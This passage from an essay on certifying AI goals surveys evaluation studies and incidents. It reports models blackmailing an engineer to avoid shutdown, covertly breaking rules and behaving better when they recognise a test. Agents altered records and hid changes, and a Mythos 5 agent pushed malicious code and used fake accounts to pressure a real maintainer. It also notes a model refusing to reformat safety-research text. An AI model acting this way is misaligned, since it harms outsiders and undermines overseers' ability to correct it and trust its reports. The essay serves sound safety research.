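This is a substantial assumption, because an assistant might have learned one habit from training examples that mention a reviewer and another from examples that don't, with no single aim behind both. Brown and Young's maze agents chose between objects as if they had a fairly consistent ranking, which is some evidence that trained systems can have stable goals. But those agents operated in a much simpler environment than a booking assistant does.

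Knowing that a model's goal is stable also doesn't tell us which goal it has. An assistant that aims to report honestly and one that aims to avoid getting caught could both behave well 99.9% of the time in the supervised tests. Both goals are stable, but the two assistants would behave very differently without a reviewer. Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous goals applies here, so the company would still need tests that distinguish between the two goals.

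Knowing an agent's goal doesn't always let an observer predict its behaviour either. The imaginary medical AI wanted its patients to be healthy, but an observer couldn't predict its choice of treatment without knowing what it believed about the second drug. Bellot and colleagues also consider agents that only roughly maximise their utility. Such an agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by some margin. An assistant that wants to save money might reliably turn down a flight that costs €200 more than another, but not one that costs €2 more.

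Given these difficulties, a practical person may ask why the goal matters. The company wants cheap flights and honest reports. If it knows how often it will get them, it has no use for a further claim about what the assistant is "after", which only leads to arguments about whether software can be after anything.

That is right for the kinds of case the tests cover. For the others, the formula gives only a range, such as 40.0% to 99.96%, and narrowing it requires a reason to expect one action over another in untested situations. A goal can provide such a reason. Bellot and colleagues use the example of a bear, which hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, even though nobody has observed them in the new conditions. Similarly, someone who knew that an assistant aimed to save the company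 money could predict what it would do with a sponsored flight before any site had sold one.

We can also predict how a system will behave in new situations without knowing its goal. "It buys the first suitable flight on the list" is a rule and hardly a goal, but it is enough to predict the response to sponsored flights. Knowing the goal helps more with systems like the CoinRun agent, which adjust their steps to each new situation.

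But a prediction based on a goal is only as reliable as the evidence for that goal. Suppose the company saw only the supervised tests and concluded that its assistant aimed to report honestly. It would then expect good conduct in about 99.9% of all cases, but the true figure in deployment is 97%. The formula's range is wide, but it includes the true figure.

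## Do those assumptions hold for current language models?

The booking assistant is invented, but experiments on real language models bear on the same assumptions. No study has checked all six for one model in one product. Most of the assumptions have failed in at least one study, though in one case good conduct did carry over to situations quite unlike those in training.

### From giving advice to taking action

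Developers used to do most of a language model's safety training through conversations, but agents can also send emails, edit files and run programs. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

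Anthropic found a similar gap in its own Claude models. Its *Agentic misalignment* tested models as agents in fictional companies, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this largely to the Claude 4 models' safety training, almost all of which was ordinary chat without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but overlap failed when agents met kinds of cases that the training had left out.

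Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
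| The same kind of dilemmas, with good actions and good reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The assistant has no tools, and nobody is threatening to shut it down. Yet this training reduced misconduct as much as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests.

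The last two rows are also a real example of two policies with the same score. Kutasov and colleagues ran both models through a broader automated audit that looks for other kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on advice did better. A misconduct rate of 1% is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere if the developers reached it by training on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide a problem without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

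The result for advice is good evidence that conduct can carry over. These conversations would not have taught the model a narrow rule about leaving engineers' private lives alone, and learning only to talk well about ethics would not have changed how it acted. Something more general must have changed, though the experiment doesn't establish what. The reasons in the answers seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of 1%.

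Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also helped, cutting an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution remained after a later round of reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Their audit also covers a limited set of failures. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. Researchers could not have used a low blackmail rate to predict whether agents would do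 these things.

Many tests also don't cover long tasks. Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored use inside the company. A day is too short to observe much of what an agent might do over a long task.

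### Telling a test from real use

In the blackmail study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. This alone doesn't show that recognising a test improves conduct, because the same line of reasoning might have produced both the statement and the choice. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they are aware of being evaluated. They also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike the training. Because awareness of being evaluated also reduces covert actions, part of that improvement may not carry over to real use.

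*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. The study was done at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude as a coding assistant, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulator where another model played the user and the tools. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

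That is encouraging, because if a model's only clue were a yes-or-no cue that is right 62% of the time, then under Santos-Grueiro's limit of √(2I), its rate of misconduct could differ between tests and real use by at most 24 percentage points. The true limit could be higher, since a model may detect more than it can report when asked.

In the scenarios that Souly and colleagues cared about most, however, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research, such as work on making models less inclined to preserve themselves. The models could tell these sessions from ordinary coding, often because the work was unusually sensitive. Better fake tools won't solve this, because the models are reacting to the task itself. Souly and colleagues point out that this wouldn't matter if real use contained the same mix of tasks, because the model would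 then be equally suspicious there. For now, such tasks are probably rare in real use.

None of the four models in the study clearly sabotaged anything. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but those people checked were all false alarms. This is evidence of good conduct, though it would be stronger if the models had been unable to recognise the scenarios. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

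AISI's researchers did see one behavior carry over from their tests to real work. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it called inappropriate. It later refused twice to help the researchers themselves, once when they asked it only to reformat text describing the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but direct comparisons of this kind are scarce.

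According to Santos-Grueiro, predicting a model's behaviour in real use from tests relies on a "stationarity assumption" that the two settings lead to sufficiently similar policies. With frozen weights, this depends on whether the model sees similar inputs in both. The AISI results suggest that the inputs are roughly similar for everyday coding but not for high-stakes research. Santos-Grueiro also warns that tougher tests are not enough, because training against tests that a model can recognise may teach it to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

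### The same model in a different system

People use a language model through a larger system, often called a scaffold, which includes the model's standing instructions, memory and tools. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same model in different scaffolds. In one, the model answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. In the other, the scaffold makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first.

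The same scaffold can affect models differently, so an effect measured on one model may not carry over to another. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this by combining three leading models with four scaffolds and collecting 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know which scaffold each transcript used rated how well each answer helped the user verify it, for instance by stating its assumptions. A scaffold with explicit instructions to give this kind of help raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another.

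A general correction for each scaffold therefore can't make up for a failure of the first assumption, that the system stays the same. A company that swaps in a new model has to test the combination again. The experiment was small, with about 15 transcripts for each combination if they were evenly divided, and it measured a helpful habit rather than misconduct. But few other tests would have detected the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 11 well-known benchmarks, and none scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

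### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents on two cybersecurity challenges in a total of 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they were capable of. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the challenge, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

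Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, it would resemble the imaginary medical AI that wanted its patients to be healthy but was wrong about how they would respond. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access:

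1. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to it, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
3. In some copies, they let Mythos 5 carry on with its task.
4. In others, they asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the exercise.

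With about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. A mistaken belief can't fully explain this, because correcting the belief changed the model's answers but not its behavior. Mythos 5 would have done well on a test made up only of questions, as would the taxi driver who knowingly took the slower toll road.

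Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as evidence, although many human programmers use them. Sometimes it even cited the date, 2026, which was the year of its release. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incident partly to motivated reasoning,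 and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

This looks like a case in which two goals led to different behavior. As long as the permitted route works, an agent whose goal is to solve the challenge may act the same as one whose goal is to solve it within the rules. But the trade publication Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution. AISI had therefore accidentally run a test that could distinguish the two goals. The result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the feedback in training was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. If so, the feedback was incorrect, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

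Similar incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The assumption that an action has the same consequences in both settings failed here, because commands that would have been harmless in the simulation reached other people's computers. Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity of this kind, so the search can't measure how often a model misbehaves when it has one.

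### Have newer models improved?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the July incident was a fluke. They recorded how often a model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and they read the models' reasoning to see why the others stopped earlier.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
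|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

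Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to continue. It might do worse where an attack is easier, or if it had more skill. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the two later OpenAI models. Greater capability removes obstacles, and for some models the obstacles were doing much of the work. (The reasons are only indicative, because models often gave several and some were hard to classify.)

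How tightly a score of zero limits the true rate also depends on how independent the runs are. GPT-5.5's 500 runs consisted of 100 challenges, each attempted five times. If all 500 runs were independent, its true rate in challenges like these would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the model behaves the same way on every attempt at a challenge, the data rule out only rates above about 3%.

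The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, which might mean their training improved. They were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but it recognised such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from behaving better and how much from recognising tests better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains it.

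eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, in a separate simulated assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% before. AISI's figure for the same model was much lower, at 0.3%. The two figures don't contradict each other, since they cover different actions in different scenarios, and both show an improvement. But a reader who had seen only one of them would have a very different idea of how Mythos 5.1 behaves from a reader who had seen only the other.

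### Realism, instructions and role-play

One rival explanation for these results is that the simulations were unconvincing. A model that correctly recognizes a simulation may attack because nobody will get hurt. This is a serious problem for the GPT-6 Astra results. That model stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay analysis. Mythos 5, the other Claude models and GPT-5.5 made such statements in fewer than 10% of runs, and Mythos 5's original attack took place on the real internet.

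The replays are hard to interpret because the added statements that everything was real were true of the July incident but false of the simulator. A model would therefore have been right to ignore them. But Mythos 5 repeated them when asked, so it didn't consistently treat them as false. A model can also believe it is in a simulation when it isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that its models mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic.

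Perhaps, instead, nobody had told the models clearly enough what they were not allowed to do. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to deceive outsiders. An experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues gives this explanation good support. Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 runs with the original summary, but in only 3 of 25 when they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack.

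So an instruction had an effect that 16 pieces of information about the victim did not. That is useful to anyone who deploys such a model, but it doesn't resolve the concern about goals. AISI (2026) defines alignment as acting reliably as intended, which includes respecting "the limits it has been given". In July, the important limit was one that the testers had taken for granted. People who use an assistant take many limits for granted, and a model that respects only written limits will behave well only where someone thought to write them down. Three violations in 25 runs is also a high rate for an explicit prohibition, even if a prohibition in a summary has less authority than one in the user's own instructions.

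The last explanation is role-play. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 took the blackmail scenarios for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The benefit of training on stories about well-behaved AIs also fits this explanation.

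If role-play is the cause, misconduct should be more common in situations that resemble fiction, such as a hacking contest, than in ordinary tasks such as booking flights. That would help testers predict where trouble is likely. The conduct could still do harm, because an agent with real tools affects real people even when it is playing a part. The maintainer in July would have received the same malicious code and messages from fake accounts if the model had only been acting out a story.

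## What evidence besides a steady score could support a claim about goals?

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. But in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated cybersecurity challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8 did, a difference not reflected in their similar overall ratings.

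A company making a claim about its model's goal therefore needs other evidence. Several kinds exist, and each supports some of the six assumptions better than others.

### Tests that separate rival goals

Distinguishing tests support the fifth assumption directly, but someone has to build them. For the booking assistant, testers might work like this:

1. They describe the intended goal precisely enough to say what counts as success in odd cases.
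2. They list whatever always went along with success in training, such as a place at the top of the list or an approving reviewer. Each item suggests a rival goal.
3. For each rival, they look for a situation in which it calls for a different action from the intended goal.
4. They train a second model to pursue the rival on purpose, and check that it fails the test.

The last step resembles what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Without one, testers can't tell whether a clean result reflects a good model or a weak test.

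Language models can help with the second step. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) shows a model how another model's answers changed during training and prompts it to list the distinct objectives that the training seems to be optimising. Such a list can include only objectives that left a visible trend in the answers and that people can put into words. Few testers would have written down the goal of the maze agents that probably looked for their target in the green channel of the image.

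Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that needs no list of rivals. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy π with the smallest regret on the worst possible mix:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

Here Λ is a mix of levels, and G(π; Λ) is the average reward that π loses on that mix compared with the best policy.

Ordinary training can produce a mouse that always runs to the corner, because levels with the cheese elsewhere are too rare to lower its average score much. An adversary that chooses the levels will pick only the ones with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret then rises to nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the policy loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels from the same space, including one where the cheese is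 never in the corner.

Nobody can search every mix, so practical methods approximate the adversary:

1. The program generates new levels and estimates the mouse's regret on each.
2. It stores the levels with the highest regret.
3. It trains the mouse on stored levels and updates the estimates.
4. In a more advanced version, called ACCEL, it also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited ones where regret is high.

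The usual estimate of regret is the best reward the mouse has ever earned on a level minus its current average there. In these simple games, the researchers could also compute the true maximum for comparison.

In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when the cheese was elsewhere in just 1% of training levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with the true maximum performed well in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

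ACCEL failed in the game with keys and chests when it had to estimate regret, doing worse than ordinary training. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the mouse rarely earned a high reward by luck, so its best reward so far was a poor estimate of the highest possible reward. As a result, ACCEL underestimated the mouse's regret on the distinguishing levels.

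The method also requires a space of levels that contains the right situations and a reward that is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases. A booking company could use the method without thinking of the goal "buy the first suitable flight", but only if its simulator could produce a list of flights that isn't in price order. Developers would still have to anticipate the kinds of situation that reveal a rival goal, which is probably easier than anticipating the goal itself.

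### How many clean tests are enough?

Kaur lists three conditions for inferring how a model will behave in deployment from how it behaves in tests. The tests must include enough trials, their inputs must be representative of deployment, and the good behavior must extend beyond the inputs tested.

The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

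(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has only 520, so a run without failures shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, at the same confidence. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time.

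Kaur allows for reworded versions of the same prompt by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a standard correction in which m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. If the 3,000 trials were 300 prompts with 10 wordings each, and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9. The trials would then count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.19%.

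These bounds apply only to the distribution that the testers sampled. Suppose one in 10,000 of their flight lists has a sponsored flight at the top. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests include no such list, so assistant B, which always buys the first suitable flight, will probably pass. The company may then correctly say that the assistant chooses an overpriced sponsored flight on fewer than one in 1,000 lists like those in the tests. But if half of the lists in deployment have a sponsored flight at the top, the assistant will choose one about half the time.

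Kaur's second condition is meant to prevent this. Prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Kaur points out that these queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers write.

For the third condition, testers can translate the requests, put them in the past tense or turn them into role-play. A model that refuses only the original wording has learned to recognise a phrase. Kaur recommends reporting how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones. That figure is better evidence about a goal than another thousand trials of familiar attacks.

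### Records of how the model got there

Testers who keep full records can also check how a model succeeded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, steps and outputs. It cites a study by Levy and others of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

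Kirgis and colleagues give an example from a benchmark in which agents serve an airline's simulated customers. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked about equally reliable by the usual score. But in 13 tasks where the customer keeps pressing for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini to give in and grant a forbidden refund, credit or upgrade. Following the policy and pleasing the customer require different actions in these tasks, so by reading the logs, the researchers could use an ordinary benchmark as a distinguishing test.

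Reading the logs also showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, some because the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the agents' average score rose from 20.8% to 40%.

One objection is that reading long logs takes a lot of work, and that researchers usually hand it to AI judges, which make mistakes. The airline study gives some support to this, since GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty and the researchers agreed about only 23. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is often more useful than additional runs. That seems right so long as people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

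Logs also help with the second assumption, because they record what an action did and not only whether the task succeeded. But if two goals call for the same steps in a situation, a log showing no bad actions is no evidence about which goal the model has. The model's written reasoning can sometimes provide that evidence, though it may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

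### Looking inside the model

If a model's words and actions fit two goals equally well, its internal workings might still differ depending on which goal it has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a blind audit to test ways of finding such a difference. They gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of them found it.

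This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained not to confess. The agent questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any of them was right.

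The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many openings for a text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the audited model's internal activity helped less. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47%. On the hardest, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22%.

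Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects 58% of hidden goals, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has one by 0.42. If it detects 22%, a clean result multiplies those odds by only 0.78. If anything, these figures overstate how much a clean result shows, because the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms and each model had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually.

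Audits can be more useful for suggesting rival goals that testers had missed. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditing agent discovered this once in 16 audits by chat alone, and 8 times when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can name. Features related to regulation and criticism of government had led the agent to ask about AI policy. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find this. It instead made the models write the *user's* side of a conversation. They often produced users from Anthropic, so the agent tried posing as one. In both cases, the clue suggested a test that could distinguish between the rival goals, and the evidence came from that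 test.

A more direct approach would be to read the goal from the model's internal activity. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encoded the next task. From this output they could usually describe the task several tokens before the model began to write the code. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same task there up to 96% of the time. This shows that the encoding influences what the model does rather than merely correlating with it.

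The readouts mostly recovered a goal that the prompt had already stated. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, the readout identified the rule in 36% of cases on average. For a model whose training had made it misbehave broadly, the only evidence is a set of selected examples, and the readouts didn't always match what the model went on to write. The model also appears to infer its current goal repeatedly from the text in its context, so testers who knew its goal in one prompt would still have to find out its goal in a different one.

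Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and towards work on specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. A certificate that depended on a complete account of a model's goals would therefore require something that few people are now trying to produce.

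Narrower findings can still be useful evidence. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, also from June 2026, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. This was a more specific warning about what happened in July than the overall rating of "low". It was also evidence against the idea that such a model would stop once it understood it was doing harm.

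### Evidence from real use

The surest way to get cases like those in deployment is to deploy the system, and companies often do this in stages. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic released Mythos 5 first to selected partners, while paying customers got Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. A company's own staff can use a system even earlier. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page listed a report on unintended actions the company had observed in evaluations and internal use.

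Real cases don't come from a different setting, so they help with overlap and with the assumption that grouping cases accounts for the difference between settings. But this holds only for the users at that stage. Opower's first ten sites responded unusually well to its reports on electricity use, and a company's staff or chosen partners may be just as unrepresentative of the public. The first assumption also fails if the public version has different safeguards, although Anthropic expected Fable 5's level of alignment to be similar because the underlying model was the same.

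The drawback is that people may be harmed before the company learns anything. To establish from real use that a model causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a company needs about 3,000 harmless ones. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, then 3,000 cases will include three harmful ones on average. That may be acceptable when the harm is an overpriced flight that the company can refund, but not when it is an attack on a hospital's computers. Even in testing, some of the best evidence about Mythos 5 came only after the model, connected to the live internet, had targeted a real project. Anthropic has since said that it plans to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review that incident and the others.

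Staged release therefore works best for harms that are small, visible and reversible. The company also needs people who read the logs and have the authority to stop the rollout.

### What a certificate could say

"The assistant is robust" is too short to be checked. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution states the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the limits within which it holds. The proposal concerns claims that AI systems make about people, such as whether a job applicant is diligent, but it can be adapted to claims about an AI system. An assessor could reach one of four findings:

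- The claim has no clear meaning, so the institution must rewrite or withdraw it.
- The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must find more or claim less.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and only that use may go ahead.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

A certificate for the booking assistant might then contain these entries, with invented results:

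| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, with the tools, memory settings and filters listed in the annex |
| Setting | Requests in English or German for flights within Europe, on two named booking sites |
| Shifts tested | Order of the list, sponsored flights at the top, foreign prices, and whether the instructions mention a review |
| Result | With a sponsored flight at the top, the assistant chose it over a cheaper suitable one in none of 3,000 independent requests that mentioned a review and none of 3,000 that did not. With 95% confidence, each rate is below 0.1% for requests like these |
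| Rival goals excluded | Buying whatever comes first; saving money only when someone will check |
| Assumptions | Within each language and type of trip, real requests resemble the tested ones. Nothing in the tests revealed that they were tests |
| Not covered | Other rival goals, other sites, and any task besides booking |
| Expiry | A new model version, a new tool, or a change in how a site ranks flights |
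| Responsible | The travel manager, who can suspend the assistant |

"Excluded" here means that an assistant that consistently pursued the rival goal would have failed the tests. The certificate doesn't name the assistant's goal. A company that wanted to add "it aims to save money" would also have to list the assumption that the assistant has a single stable goal.

Regulators and firms could fairly object that this asks too much. A small company can't build simulators, train models with rival goals and hire auditors for every product, and a regulator may have few people able to judge the results. The number of trials required can also be very large. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 trials and an acceptable one fails half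 as often, 915 trials without a failure are enough. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 trials, and the acceptable one still fails half as often, the regulator needs 92,097. The process could also become paperwork for its own sake. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* concedes that a completed template provides no assurance and that nobody has yet shown that its proposal works.

A firm can scale much of the burden to the stakes, as that paper recommends. A developer can test a model once and share the results with its customers, who then need to check only what differs in their own use. Some of the entries take almost no work. A firm that has run 520 clean trials can report the bound of 0.57% instead of "no failures", and any firm can write down which rival goals it considered, or that it considered none, which a buyer would want to know. A firm can also claim less, which takes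 less work than running more tests.

The objection is strongest for rare catastrophes. Suppose an unsafe model would cause a catastrophe in fewer than about one in 72,000 trials, and an acceptable model would do so half as often. Then even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For such cases, Kaur recommends that the company say that no feasible number of clean tests can certify the model, and state what other evidence it relies on.
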